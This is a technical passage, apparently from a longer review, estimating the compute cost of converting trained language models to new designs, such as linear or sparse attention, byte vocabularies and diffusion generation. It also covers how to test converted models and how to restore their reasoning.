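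The new layers use Lightning Attention, a simple form of linear attention in which each head has a fixed decay factor. The team copied the old query, key and value matrices into them and initialised the new gates and normalisation steps randomly. It spaced the softmax layers evenly, then continued ordinary pre-training on text from the original corpus, in 4,096-token pieces, without first matching the layers one by one. The smaller model took 600 billion tokens, or 3% of the original training, and the larger took 1 trillion, or 5%.

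Both models then went through the same kind of mid-training as the originals, with texts of up to 128,000 tokens and more reasoning data. They recovered over 98% of the original scores in most categories. Han and colleagues report small deficits in reasoning and professional knowledge, and suggest that the models lost some knowledge during the extra training. Such a loss is odd when the training corpus is the same, and lost precision in the new attention layers could also explain part of the deficits.

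The deficits mostly stayed small after post-training. The larger model scored 90.7 on the 2024 AIME, against 91.0 for its sister model with softmax attention, and 70.4 against 70.8 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Raje and colleagues' much cheaper conversion of a smaller model lost far more on the same AIME. The smaller Ring model trailed its sister by slightly more than the larger one did, scoring 59.5 against 62.6 on LiveCodeBench and 65.7 against 68.2 on GPQA Diamond. On DROP, the larger model gained about six points and the smaller lost about five, so any single result is weak evidence.

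Research conversions achieved most of their recovery with a thousandth of these token counts by using the old model as a teacher, while the Ling Team used plain next-token prediction. The team also had a commercial reason to recover the last few percent, and it had the original training data to help do so. It is unknown how many of the trillion tokens went toward that last few percent.

The conversion also took engineering work that a token count doesn't include. The popular programs for serving language models did not fully support the new layers, so the team wrote its own fast routines for them. Reinforcement learning also became unstable when the serving software stored the linear layers' state in 16-bit numbers, because rounding errors build up as the state carries over from token to token, so the team had to use 32 bits. In return, the converted models generate text faster than their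 softmax counterparts once an answer passes 4,000 tokens, and more than twice as fast at 64,000.

### Ling and Ring 2.6, where repair and new training overlap

In June 2026 the same company applied the approach to a trillion-parameter model with about 63 billion parameters active per token. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) call it "architectural migration pre-training" in *Ling and Ring 2.6 Technical Report* and present it as an alternative to training from scratch. Seven in every eight layers now use Lightning Attention. The rest use multi-head latent attention, a form of softmax attention that stores a compressed version of each token's keys and values.

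According to the model card *Ling-2.6-1T-base*, the company first converted some layers to Lightning Attention, with a warm-up, then converted the others to latent attention, with a second warm-up, and only then continued pre-training the whole model. Making the replacements one at a time means the old weights never have to adapt to both kinds of error at once.

The whole process took about 9.6 trillion tokens, including mid-training on texts of up to 256,000 tokens. That is 48% of the 20 trillion tokens used to train the previous generation. By the $6ND$ rule, it required $3.6\times10^{24}$ FLOP, more than the full training of many smaller models. Not all of this training went to repairing the converted model.

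Most of it probably did not. The training mix included tool use and coding tasks, long documents, material chosen to add scientific and factual knowledge, and text in 21 languages. The scores changed to match:

| Test | Trillion-parameter model, before | After | 104-billion-parameter model, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 20.9 | 38.3 | 10.0 | 18.3 |
| LongBench v2 (long documents) | 30.0 | 43.5 | 33.4 | 34.2 |
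| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 90.6 | 91.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 67.9 | 67.8 | 60.7 | 61.4 |
| HumanEval-Plus (programming) | 83.5 | 86.0 | 83.5 | 81.1 |

The near doubling of the SimpleQA score must come from new training, because repairing attention cannot teach a model that many obscure facts. The trillion-parameter model improved on 14 of the 15 tests in its model card. The smaller model, which went through the same migration, improved on 13 of the 15 tests in *Ling-2.6-flash-base* and scored slightly lower on the other two, both coding tests.

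The card gives a single total for migration, continued pre-training and mid-training. If the repair took about a trillion tokens, as it did for the larger Ring-linear model in the team's earlier work, it used roughly a tenth of that total, or 5% as many tokens as the original training. The second change of attention may have added to that.

A company that already plans to train its old model on several trillion new tokens can change the architecture first and use the same tokens to repair the model. Migration then adds only the training needed to match the loss the unconverted model would have reached. This is probably the most useful way to measure the cost of migration for firms that update their models regularly, but it requires estimating how the old model would have improved.

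### Brumby-14B and the cost of training from scratch

The start-up Manifest AI made the most radical change on the smallest budget. In October 2025 it took Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, and replaced all of its attention with a layer called power retention. This is linear attention with a particular choice of $\phi$. For a power of 2, which Manifest AI used, $\phi$ turns a vector into the products of its entries taken two at a time, so that

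$$\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k)=(q\cdot k)^2$$

A key of 128 numbers has 8,256 distinct products of this kind, so the layer's state is correspondingly larger than in plain linear attention and the stored tokens interfere less with one another.

The retraining took 60 hours on 32 H100 chips and cost about $4,000, according to Manifest AI's *Brumby-14b-base*. After 3,000 updates, the model's loss on the new training data was as low as Qwen's. The test scores show how little that guarantees:

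| Test | Qwen3-14B-Base | Brumby-14B-Base | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 55 | 36 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 75 | 57 | 76% |
| MMLU | 78 | 71 | 91% |
| ARC | 94 | 89 | 95% |
| HellaSwag | 81 | 77 | 95% |
| GSM8K | 84 | 88 | 105% |
| MATH | 54 | 62 | 115% |

MMLU-Pro questions usually have ten options, so guessing should score about 10%. With that subtracted from both scores, the converted model kept only 58% of the original model's score. The gains in mathematics probably come from the new training text, which followed the recipe of an Nvidia model, and they make an average across tests overstate how well the conversion worked.

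Manifest AI compares its $4,000 with a typical cost of about $200,000 for training a model of this size from scratch. That figure does not fit the model it started from. Qwen3-14B-Base has 14.8 billion parameters and trained on 36 trillion tokens, according to the hosting page *Qwen3-14B-Base* (2025). The stages in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) add up to about the same: over 30 trillion tokens of general text, about 5 trillion of higher-quality text and some hundreds of billions in long documents. The compute was therefore

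$$6\times14.8\times10^{9}\times36\times10^{12}\approx3.2\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

At $2 per chip-hour and the speed that Ettinger and colleagues achieved on H100 chips, this would cost about $4.7 million. If the chips ran at their full theoretical speed, it would still cost about $1.8 million. At the speed they achieved, $200,000 pays for about 1.5 trillion tokens, or 4% of Qwen's.

At the same speed, Manifest AI's 1,920 chip-hours come to about $2.6\times10^{21}$ FLOP. That is enough to train on about 30 billion tokens, and it is 0.08% of the compute used to train the original Qwen model. The usual comparison therefore overstates the compute used for the conversion relative to the model it started from. But a model trained from scratch to match Brumby's 36% on MMLU-Pro would not have needed all of Qwen's 36 trillion tokens, so the true ratio of conversion compute to from-scratch compute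 is above 0.08%. Manifest AI's own comparison implies 2%, which may be reasonable for a model of Brumby's quality.

### The ratios side by side

The next table uses the original model's token count as a stand-in for training the new design from scratch. It includes the indexer warm-ups.

| Converted model | What changed | Repair tokens | Original tokens | Migration ratio, by tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
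| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Full to sparse attention | 946 billion | 14.8 trillion | 6% | About equal |
| GLM-5 | Full to sparse attention | 23 billion | 28.5 trillion | 0.08% | About equal |
| Ring-mini-linear 2.0 | 4 in 5 layers to linear | 600 billion | 20 trillion | 3% | Over 98% in most categories |
| Ring-flash-linear 2.0 | 7 in 8 layers to linear | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 5% | Over 98% in most categories |
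| Ling-2.6-1T | 7 in 8 layers to linear, the rest to latent attention | 9.6 trillion, with much new training | 20 trillion | 48% at most | Better on 14 of 15 tests |
| Brumby-14B | All layers to power retention | About 30 billion (estimate) | 36 trillion | 0.08% | 65% to 115%, depending on the test |

GLM-5 and Brumby have the same ratio but very different results. GLM-5's sparse attention keeps the old calculation and applies it to fewer tokens, while Brumby's power retention replaces the calculation in every layer. The ratios for the Ring models omit mid-training, for which Han and colleagues give no token count. None of the ratios includes post-training, which a company has to repeat on a converted base model. For DeepSeek-V3.2, post-training cost more than 10% as much as pre-training, so it probably cost more than the conversion.

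A share of tokens equals the same share of compute only when the texts are of similar length. Pre-training mostly uses pieces of about 4,000 tokens, in which comparing queries with keys adds little compute. At 128,000 tokens with full attention, those comparisons nearly triple the compute per token, by the rule in *How To Scale Your Model*. DeepSeek's 6% of the tokens would then take about 18% of the compute.

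The actual figure is lower because DeepSeek trained with the sparse attention it was installing. Each token attended to at most 2,048 others, which is also the average in an ordinary 4,096-token text, so the main attention took no more compute than in pre-training. Only the indexer's compute grew with text length. DeepSeek's ratio by compute is therefore between 6% and 18%, probably towards the lower end. The same reasoning puts GLM-5, with texts of up to about 200,000 tokens, between 0.08% and 0.3%. The Ring repairs used 4,096-token pieces, so their 3% and 5% need no correction.

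### Conversions that did not work

Published ratios come mostly from projects that went well, and the developers usually chose the tests. A company that converts a model successfully has a product to announce and a reason to explain the method. If the conversion fails, the company can keep the old attention mechanism or train the new design from scratch, and outsiders may never hear of the attempt.

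Zhipu's report is a partial exception, because it includes four conversions that the company rejected. The GLM-5 team tested them in a model of 9 billion parameters before settling on sparse attention. Each conversion replaced half of the attention layers and used 190 billion tokens of training. Two used sliding windows, which limit each token's attention to the tokens shortly before it. The third used Gated DeltaNet, and the fourth used a simplified version that leaves out the gates and the convolution so that it adds no new weights. The table shows the scores on texts of 128,000 tokens. RepoQA tests whether a model can find a function in a body of code from a description.

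| Attention in half of the layers | RULER | RepoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention (original) | 75.3 | 65.8 |
| Sliding window, every second layer | 44.9 | 39.3 |
| Sliding window, layers chosen by search | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 64.0 | 56.2 |
| Simplified Gated DeltaNet | 67.0 | 58.5 |

A large token budget evidently does not prevent losses in every conversion. These losses occurred even though the conversions used more than 60 times as many tokens as Raje and colleagues used to repair their hybrids, and the models had twice the share of softmax layers. The test texts were twice as long as the training texts, which made the tests harder, but Gated DeltaNet also lost 8.6 points on RULER at the training length.

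The trials also took more compute than the conversion they led to. By the $6ND$ rule, four runs of 190 billion tokens on a 9-billion-parameter model take $4.1\times10^{22}$ FLOP. Adapting GLM-5 on 20 billion tokens took $4.8\times10^{21}$ FLOP, about an eighth as much. Counting the rejected trials would raise the GLM-5 ratio in the table from 0.08% to about 0.7%, which is still a small fraction of the original training compute.

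## Transplanting weights into a model of another size, vocabulary or generation order

Some redesigns go further than an attention swap and change the model's size, vocabulary or generation order. Migration takes the least compute when the new model can start out producing exactly the same outputs as the old one.

### Growing a model without changing its output

Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, showed how to enlarge a trained network without changing its output. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

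$$h_1=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;3x_1-x_2),\qquad y=2h_1+4h_2$$

For the input $x_1=1$, $x_2=2$, the hidden units are 3 and 1, so $y=10$. To add a third hidden unit, copy the incoming weights of $h_2$ to $h_3$ and split its outgoing weight of 4 equally between the two:

$$y=2h_1+2h_2+2h_3=6+2+2=10$$

The new network gives the same output as the old one for every input, because $h_3$ always equals $h_2$. In general, if a unit ends up with $c$ copies, each copy keeps the old incoming weights and gets $1/c$ of the old outgoing weights.

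The copies then need a little random noise. Two identical units with identical outgoing weights receive identical updates, so without noise they would stay duplicates and the extra capacity would go unused.

The method makes a network deeper by inserting a layer that passes its input through unchanged. In a transformer, each module adds its output to the token's vector, so a new layer whose last matrix is all zeros leaves the vector as it was. Widening a transformer's vectors by copying entries is harder because the normalisation steps divide by the typical size of the entries, which changes unless every entry is copied the same number of times.

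The group tested the method on an image classifier. It trained a narrow version with about 30% of the usual parameters in most layers, widened it to the standard size and continued training. The widened network reached the same final accuracy as one trained from random weights, but sooner. The group also tried a more general approach, training a new network of any design to predict the old network's hidden layers, but found no worthwhile speed-up. Matching hidden layers works much better in attention conversions, perhaps because each new layer sits inside a model that already works.

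Growth methods for language models often do not exactly preserve the smaller model's function. Depth stacking, for example, builds a deep model from repeated copies of a shallow model's trained layers. Wenyu Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that a stacked model of 7 billion parameters needed about a third fewer tokens than ordinary training to reach the same loss (194 billion rather than 300 billion).

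### Turning a dense model into a mixture of experts

Sparse upcycling turns an ordinary (dense) transformer into a mixture-of-experts model. It copies each feed-forward network several times to make the experts and adds a small router that chooses a few of them for each token. If the router's weights $g_e$ for the chosen experts add up to one, the output is unchanged at first, because all the experts are still the same network $F$:

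$$\sum_e g_e\,F(x)=F(x)$$

When feed-forward networks hold three quarters of the parameters, replacing each network with eight experts of the same size makes the model 6.25 times as large. If the router chooses two experts per token, the active parameters, and so the training compute per token, rise by a factor of only 1.75.

Google researchers introduced upcycling, which turns a trained dense model into a mixture-of-experts model, in 2022. They found that upcycled models clearly beat their dense originals after extra training that used about half of the original compute. A mixture-of-experts model trained from random weights needed about 120% of the dense model's compute to catch up with the upcycled one.

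While developing OLMoE in 2024, the Allen Institute for AI upcycled a dense model trained on 2 trillion tokens and found a much smaller advantage. A model trained from random weights caught up with the upcycled one after about 500 billion tokens, 25% of the number used to train the dense model. One likely reason is that experts that start as copies take a long time to specialise. A laboratory that plans to train on more than 500 billion tokens would do better to start from random weights, even if it already has the dense model.

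### Adding depth by repetition, and removing parameters

A model can also gain depth without adding parameters by running some of its layers several times. If a 24-layer model runs its middle eight layers four times, each token passes through 48 layers. The weights take up no more memory, but the compute per token doubles, so $N$ in the $6ND$ rule must include the repeated layers once for each time they run.

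The repeated layers now receive their own output, which did not happen in their earlier training. In 2025, Sean McLeish and colleagues dealt with this by gradually increasing the number of repetitions while training converted language models. On mathematics, the converted models did better than the originals given the same amount of additional compute.

Pruning makes a model smaller. Developers run the model on a small sample of text, measure which units, attention heads or layers contribute least, and delete them. This changes the model's output, so they then use distillation, training the smaller model to imitate the original. In 2024, Nvidia used this approach to make its 8- and 4-billion-parameter Minitron models from a 15-billion-parameter model. Each smaller model needed up to 40 times fewer training tokens than a model trained from scratch.

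For the whole family, Nvidia put the compute saving at only 1.8 times. Training all three models from scratch on the same text would take compute in proportion to their total size, 15 + 8 + 4 = 27 billion parameters. With pruning, the largest model still takes the full 15, and the two smaller ones add well under 1. The saving of 40 times therefore applies only to a laboratory that already has the large model or needs it anyway.

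The approach also works on models that are not pure transformers. In 2025 Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter Mamba-transformer hybrid on 20 trillion tokens, then pruned it to 9 billion parameters and released it as Nemotron Nano 2.

### Ten months of changes to one agent

The longest well-documented series of transplants was in OpenAI Five, a system that learned the five-against-five video game Dota 2 by playing against itself. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained one agent from June 2018 to April 2019 while the network, its inputs, its possible actions and the game itself kept changing. The final network had about 159 million parameters, most of them in a single recurrent layer.

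The team called each transplant "surgery". Where possible, it built a new network that gave the same action probabilities as the old one in every situation, as Net2Net does, and then resumed training. Some changes allowed only an approximate match. The team carried out more than twenty surgeries, and many other attempts failed. It moved the agent to a new version of the game eight days before the agent beat the world champions, which left no time to train a new one.

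OpenAI then trained a second agent, Rerun, from random weights, using only the final design and settings.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, in petaFLOP/s-days | 770 ± 50 | 150 ± 5 |
| Compute, in FLOP | $6.7\times10^{22}$ | $1.3\times10^{22}$ |
| Design during training | Changed over twenty times | Fixed |
| Games won against the other | Under 2% | Over 98% |

Rerun used a fifth of OpenAI Five's compute and was still improving when OpenAI stopped it. It needed so little compute only because the first project had already found the right design and settings, so the difference doesn't measure how much compute surgery wasted. It is fairer to compare surgery with restarting after each major change. Twenty restarts at 150 petaFLOP/s-days each would have taken 3,000 petaFLOP/s-days, about four times what OpenAI Five used.

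Berner and colleagues estimate that restarting, at two months per run, would have stretched the project from 10 months to 40. However, they also date Rerun from 18 May to 12 June 2019, which is less than four weeks. At that rate, the estimate would fall to about 17 months. Both estimates are probably too high, since a team facing such delays would make fewer changes and would not train every trial agent to championship level.

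OpenAI Five levelled off at a lower skill than Rerun reached, which suggests that repeated transplants can leave a model worse than one trained from scratch. But this comparison can't establish whether the surgeries caused the gap, because OpenAI Five had also spent months training with settings that the team later improved, and there was only one agent of each kind.

OpenAI's experience supports transplanting weights while the design is still changing, then training from scratch once the design is final. The run from scratch would have added about 20% to the project's compute. The percentage could be much higher for a language model, because pre-training takes most of the compute and a research team can test many design changes on small models first.

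### Replacing word pieces with bytes

A new vocabulary affects the model's input and output layers. The most drastic change is to replace word pieces with bytes, the units computers use to store text, each of which has 256 possible values. This gives the model direct access to the letters in a word like "unbelievable", which a word-piece model might read as two tokens. But an English token averages more than four bytes, so a model that treats each byte as a token has to process sequences more than four times as long.

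In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) avoided most of that extra work by running the old transformer about as many times for a given text as before. They converted Olmo 3 7B, which Ettinger and colleagues had trained on about 6 trillion tokens. In the converted model, a small recurrent network reads the bytes and groups them into patches about as long as the old tokens. The old transformer layers process one vector per patch, and a second small network turns the result back into bytes.

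The group first froze the transformer and used 9.8 billion tokens to train the new parts to imitate the old embedding table and output head. It ran the new input vectors and the old embeddings through the first four transformer layers and trained the new parts so that the results matched, because research on model stitching had shown that similar vectors can have different effects in later layers. This worked much better than matching the embeddings directly. The group then trained the whole model on 39.3 billion tokens. Together the two stages used about 0.8% as many tokens as Olmo 3's original training.

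| Test group | Olmo 3 7B | Bolmo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and letter manipulation | 56.0 | 75.1 |
| Programming | 39.5 | 40.7 |
| Mathematics | 55.3 | 48.9 |
| Multiple choice, science and medicine | 66.3 | 65.5 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 77.7 | 75.8 |
| Answers without options | 72.4 | 70.9 |

Performance fell most in mathematics. It also fell on one measure of programming, which the programming average does not show. On HumanEval, Bolmo solved fewer problems on the first attempt (40.6% against 49.0%) but more within 16 attempts (74.7% against 71.1%).

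To measure how much of the gap came from the conversion, the group also trained the unconverted Olmo 3 on the same new text for 39.3 billion tokens. Most of the gap appeared there too, so the choice of text accounted for more of it than the change to bytes. Any migration that includes further training needs this control, since otherwise losses caused by the data would be attributed to the new architecture.

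Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, made a simpler change to a larger model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which already mixes Gated DeltaNet with softmax attention. Without patches, the model takes one full step per byte. Its vocabulary of 248,320 entries already included all 256 single bytes. They deleted nearly all the other entries, leaving 384, and kept the rest of the model's weights. The embedding table and output head each shrank from 1.27 billion parameters to about 2 million.

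The group then trained the model on 7.1 billion bytes, which took about 1,430 GPU-hours and $10^{21}$ FLOP. The original model had trained on tens of trillions of tokens. Training on even 10 trillion would have taken $1.6\times10^{24}$ FLOP, so the new training used less than 0.1% as much compute. Generating the training dialogues took about another 2,190 GPU-hours. The group had the original model write all of them because training on answers from other sources had lowered accuracy by 5 to 14 points in earlier trials.

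Without visible reasoning, the byte model showed no clear loss on MATH-500, HumanEval+, MMLU-Pro or GSM8K. It fell from 88.1 to 83.4 on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exams, and from 81.9 to 76.2 on following instructions. With reasoning on, instruction-following recovered fully, but GSM8K fell from 97.0 to 93.0.

Chinese was harder to carry over than English. The model predicted English text as well as the original within the first 100 updates, but needed nearly all of the training to catch up in Chinese. The old tokenizer almost never split Chinese characters into bytes, so the model had to learn each character again as a sequence of three bytes. The model got better at swapping characters in a sentence (13.0% to 50.5%) but worse at picking a character that sounds the same as another (96.5% to 57.5%). Facts such as how a character sounds were probably stored partly in the embeddings that the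 group deleted.

The two byte conversions also differ in how fast they generate text. The 27-billion-parameter model produces Chinese text at about a quarter of the original's speed, because each step yields one byte instead of a whole token. Bolmo can use longer patches to gain speed at the expense of quality, and becomes faster than Olmo 3 at about 6.6 bytes per patch. A laboratory that generates large amounts of text could easily spend more on slower output than it saved on the conversion.

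### From left-to-right writing to diffusion

Instead of writing one token at a time from left to right, a diffusion language model starts with a stretch of blank positions, called masks, and fills in several at each step, using the text on both sides. This can make it faster. In training, the developer hides a random fraction $t$ of the tokens and minimises

$$\mathcal L=-\frac1t\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}}\log p(x_i\mid\text{visible tokens})$$

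The factor $1/t$ makes up for the smaller number of predictions when few tokens are hidden.

All of the old weights fit into the new model, but each layer receives different inputs because tokens can now attend to later positions and many positions contain masks. The outputs are also offset by one place, since a left-to-right model predicts the next token at each position, while a diffusion model predicts the hidden token at that position. *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) notes that DiffuLLaMA, an early conversion of Llama 2, handled this difference by keeping the one-place shift during training and generation.

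Kuiper and Bagheri (2026), in *BYOD*, collected the budgets of several conversions and added four of their own. The table also includes LLaDA, a diffusion model trained from scratch. The GPU-hours are for different chips, and Kuiper and Bagheri estimated those marked "about".

| Model | Weights trained | Tokens | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B, from scratch | All | 2.3 trillion | 130,000 |
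| Dream 7B | All | 580 billion | about 17,100 |
| Efficient-DLM 8B | All | 500 billion | about 16,900 |
| DiffuLLaMA 7B | All | 65 billion | about 1,900 |
| Fast-dLLM v2 7B | All | about 1 billion | 768 |
| BYOD, from Llama 3.1 8B | Small additions only | at most 0.1 billion | 3.2 |

The budgets differ by a factor of more than 5,000, partly because some models depart further from left-to-right writing than others. Fu, Whalen and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Efficient-DLM* by training Qwen2.5 1.5B on 50 billion tokens under several schemes and averaging the scores on six programming and mathematics tests.

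| Scheme | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original left-to-right model | 41.8 |
| Every token attends to the whole text | 18.1 |
| Blocks of 16 tokens, with masks in earlier blocks too | 28.2 |
| Blocks of 16 tokens, with earlier blocks complete | 37.7 |
| The same, without the one-place shift | 38.4 |

In the block schemes, the model fills in each block in any order but still writes the blocks from left to right. This is closer to what the weights had already learned, and they changed less during training. The scheme with masks in earlier blocks was a poor choice, and doubling its training tokens did not help (27.7). The best scheme recovered 92% of the original model's average score. It slightly beat the original on HumanEval but scored 34.0 on MBPP, compared with the original's 43.6.

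The token counts for block schemes understate their compute because training doubles the length of each sequence. It processes a clean copy of the text alongside the masked one to give each block a complete context.

*LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ant Group, the company behind the Ring-linear conversions, converted two of its left-to-right models into diffusion models of up to 100 billion parameters. A left-to-right model is the same as a block diffusion model with one-token blocks, so the team could increase the block size gradually, from 1 to 4, 32, 64 and finally 4,096 tokens. It trained the models at this final block size on a large body of text, then reduced the blocks to 32 tokens to make the models more efficient to run.

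The mask token never appeared in the original models' training data, and its embedding shrank almost to zero during that training. This made the first updates of the conversion dangerously large, so the team added random noise to the embedding at the start.

After post-training, the 16-billion-parameter diffusion model averaged 64.3 on 47 tests, compared with 65.8 for its left-to-right counterpart. The 100-billion-parameter diffusion model averaged 73.2, compared with 72.2 for its counterpart. The gaps were larger on some reasoning tests. On AIME 2025, the smaller diffusion model scored 36.7 against its counterpart's 47.7, while the larger scored 60.0 against 55.9. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, both diffusion models scored lower than their counterparts, with 64.2 against 79.9 for the smaller and 82.3 against 87.6 for the larger. The diffusion and left-to-right models had different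 post-training, so the conversion does not explain all of these differences. After extra training for parallel writing, the larger diffusion model produced 535 tokens per second, about twice as many as its counterpart.

Bie's team does not state how many tokens the conversion used, so its migration ratio is unknown. Dream started from Qwen2.5, which Alibaba trained on 18 trillion tokens, and was trained on another 580 billion, so its estimated ratio is about 3%. That is close to the figures for Ant Group's linear-attention repairs.

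Conversions with the smallest training budgets preserve some capabilities much better than others. Kuiper and Bagheri froze the original weights and trained only added matrices, which made up 4% to 6% of the final parameters. Their converted Qwen2.5 7B kept 87% of its score on MMLU (56.8 against 65.6) but only 45% on MATH-500 (35.2 against 78.4) and 33% on HumanEval (29.6 against 89.0). Even the MMLU score may be inflated, because the training data included practice questions from that test. Doubling the training of the Llama version raised its average score by only half a point, so the frozen weights may limit the model more than the number of training tokens does.

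Even so, their best conversion averaged 50.6, close to the 51.9 that LLaDA scored in the same tests after training on 2.3 trillion tokens. The migration ratio looks excellent against a weak from-scratch model, but the conversion lost almost a quarter of the original left-to-right model's average score of 65.7.

### Moving a fine-tuning difference to another model

A laboratory can sometimes avoid repeating post-training on a converted base model. If $\theta_{\text{base}}$ and $\theta_{\text{post}}$ are the old model's weights before and after post-training, the difference between them records what post-training changed, and the laboratory can add it to the new model:

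$$\theta_{\text{new, post}}=\theta_{\text{new}}+(\theta_{\text{post}}-\theta_{\text{base}})$$

This takes one addition per weight and no training. It makes sense only if each weight has the same function in both models, which is usually not true of separately trained networks.

The small network from the start of this section shows why. Swapping its two hidden units, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, gives a network with the same output for every input. Training has no reason to prefer one order over the other. For a layer with weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, and any matrix $P$ that reorders the units,

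$$W_2\,\max(0,\,W_1x)=(W_2P^\top)\,\max(0,\,PW_1x)$$

Reordering a layer's units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the network's output. Researchers call this permutation symmetry. A layer of 4,096 units has about $10^{13{,}000}$ equivalent orders, so two networks trained from different random weights will almost never have the same one.

Combining weights without matching the units can therefore ruin a model. Averaging the small network with its swapped copy gives each hidden unit incoming weights of 2 and 0 and an outgoing weight of 3. For the input $x_1=0$, $x_2=2$, the two original networks both output 4, but the averaged network outputs 0.

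Researchers correct for differences in unit order by matching the units of the two networks before transferring weights. They compare either the units' weights or how strongly the units respond to the same inputs, then choose the order that makes the pairs most alike. For a single layer, this is an assignment problem that can be solved exactly. In a deep network, reordering one layer affects its neighbours, so methods go through the layers repeatedly until the order stops changing. The weight changes from fine-tuning one model must be reordered in the same way before they are added to the other.

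In 2022, researchers at the University of Washington matched the units of two separately trained image classifiers and then averaged their weights with no rise in loss. This required wide networks, and both had the same architecture. If one model is wider than the other, some of its units will have no match. Matching also depends on the two networks having learned mostly the same features, which is less certain for large language models.

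A converted model avoids the problem, because it inherits the order of its units from the original. Minixhofer and colleagues used this to post-train Bolmo. They subtracted the transformer weights of the base Olmo 3 model from those of a version trained to follow instructions with reinforcement learning, then added the difference to Bolmo's transformer layers. Bolmo's score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, rose from 31.1% to 67.4%, compared with 66.9% for the post-trained Olmo 3. The transfer worked even though Bolmo reads bytes and had trained for another 39.3 billion tokens since the two models diverged.

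The small networks that read and write bytes have no counterpart in Olmo 3, so they stayed unchanged. The transfer therefore works only if the post-trained layers still work with the base model's embeddings and output head. A lab can test this before converting anything by putting the base embeddings and output head back into the post-trained version of the old model and checking its scores. The group found that models usually pass, larger ones more often than smaller ones, but that some fail.

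The same addition should be possible after an attention swap, at least for the feed-forward networks and the unchanged attention layers. The new linear layers are harder because they compute attention differently, even though their query, key and value matrices started as copies. An adjustment that improved softmax attention may not help them.

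## Checking what was lost and restoring reasoning and trained behaviour

A converted model can pass the usual tests and still fail in use. Conversion projects mostly report scores on multiple-choice common-sense questions, where the model only has to pick the most probable option without writing anything, and the text is seldom longer than a paragraph. Raje and colleagues ran harder tests on their own hybrids and on models converted with earlier methods. The table shows each converted model's score as a share of the original's.

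| Converted model | Original model | Common-sense questions | Retrieval from long text | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRWKV6-7B (RADLADS) | Qwen2.5-7B | 97% | 0.1% | 22% |
| Zebra-Llama-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 68% | 60% |
| HypeNet-5B (HALO) | Qwen3-4B | 94% | 58% | 11% |
| Raje's hybrid | Qwen3-4B | 87% | 100% | 83% |
| Raje's hybrid | MiMo-7B-RL | 94% | 101% | 93% |

On common-sense questions alone, Raje's hybrids look like the weakest of the five. QRWKV6-7B, which has no softmax layers, keeps nearly all of its common-sense score but can retrieve almost nothing. The exact figures depend on the test setup. A smaller HypeNet model found a single fact in 32,000 tokens 73% of the time in Raje's tests, while its developers reported 94%.

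### An acceptance test, cheapest checks first

A laboratory should run each of the following tests on the original model too, with the same prompts and settings. Failing an early test makes the later results hard to interpret.

1. Likelihood benchmarks measure how probable the model finds correct text, or the right answer among fixed options. A broken conversion has a high loss or scores near the level of guessing. These tests are quick, and passing them proves little.
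2. Retrieval tests hide facts in long filler text and ask for them. Failures usually grow with the length of the text and the number of similar facts. Zebra-Llama-3B found a single planted number 85% of the time in 4,000 tokens and 47% in 32,000. When the text contained several numbers under different names, its accuracy fell from 55% to 10% over the same range.
3. Long reasoning tests make the model write thousands of tokens before it answers. A failing model repeats the same phrases until it runs out of room, or drifts into prose unrelated to the problem.
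4. Knowledge tests ask for facts that are not in the prompt. A failing model is fluent and wrong. Raje's Qwen3-4B hybrid fell from 70.1 to 57.2 on the MMLU exam, which means it kept only 71% of the original's score above guessing.
5. Tool-use tests make the model act through software over many steps. It has to copy exact names and earlier results into correctly formatted commands, so poor recall would probably show up as calls to functions that don't exist or as repeated steps.
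6. Conduct tests compare what the two models refuse, and how well they follow instructions. A converted model might help with requests that the original refused, or refuse harmless ones. Neither fault lowers a capability score, so a laboratory that doesn't test for them may not notice.

Raje's group ran the first four kinds of test but did not test tool use or refusals.

### Why errors build up in a fixed-size state

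Suppose a slip leaves the state of a Gated DeltaNet layer wrong by an amount $\Delta$. If the keys and gates stay the same, the error follows the layer's own update rule:

$$\Delta_t=\alpha_t\,\Delta_{t-1}\,(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^\top)+\varepsilon_t$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is the new error the layer makes when it writes token $t$ into the state. With keys of length one, the bracket can't enlarge the old error, and the decay factor $\alpha$ shrinks it. If each new error is at most $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$ is constant, the total error stays below $\varepsilon/(1-\alpha)$. For $\alpha=0.999$, this bound is $1{,}000\varepsilon$.

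The limit holds only while the model reads text from a fixed source. When the model writes, a wrong state makes a wrong token more likely, and that token becomes the next input, so the new errors grow too. A softmax layer also reads the wrong token, but its cache still holds the exact keys and values of the original problem, and it can return to them. In a linear layer, later text has partly overwritten them.

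This is why a converted model trained only on fixed text can have a low loss and still produce long answers that get worse as they go on.

### Repairing reasoning with longer and longer answers

Raje's group addressed this with a long stage of on-policy distillation, in which the hybrid generated about 2 billion tokens with the original model as its teacher. Before that stage, the group used 100 million tokens to match the new layers to the old ones, followed by off-policy distillation with 600 million tokens on texts of 4,000 tokens and 300 million on texts of 32,000.

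The group first limited answers to 512 tokens, because longer ones would soon have strayed into text that the original model scores unreliably. It doubled the limit whenever the reverse KL divergence between the two models improved by less than 2% over 30 updates, and six doublings raised the limit to about 32,000 tokens. The hybrid thus learned to avoid straying in short answers before it had to write long ones. The group added retrieval exercises once answers reached 1,000 tokens, and later switched to harder mathematics problems.

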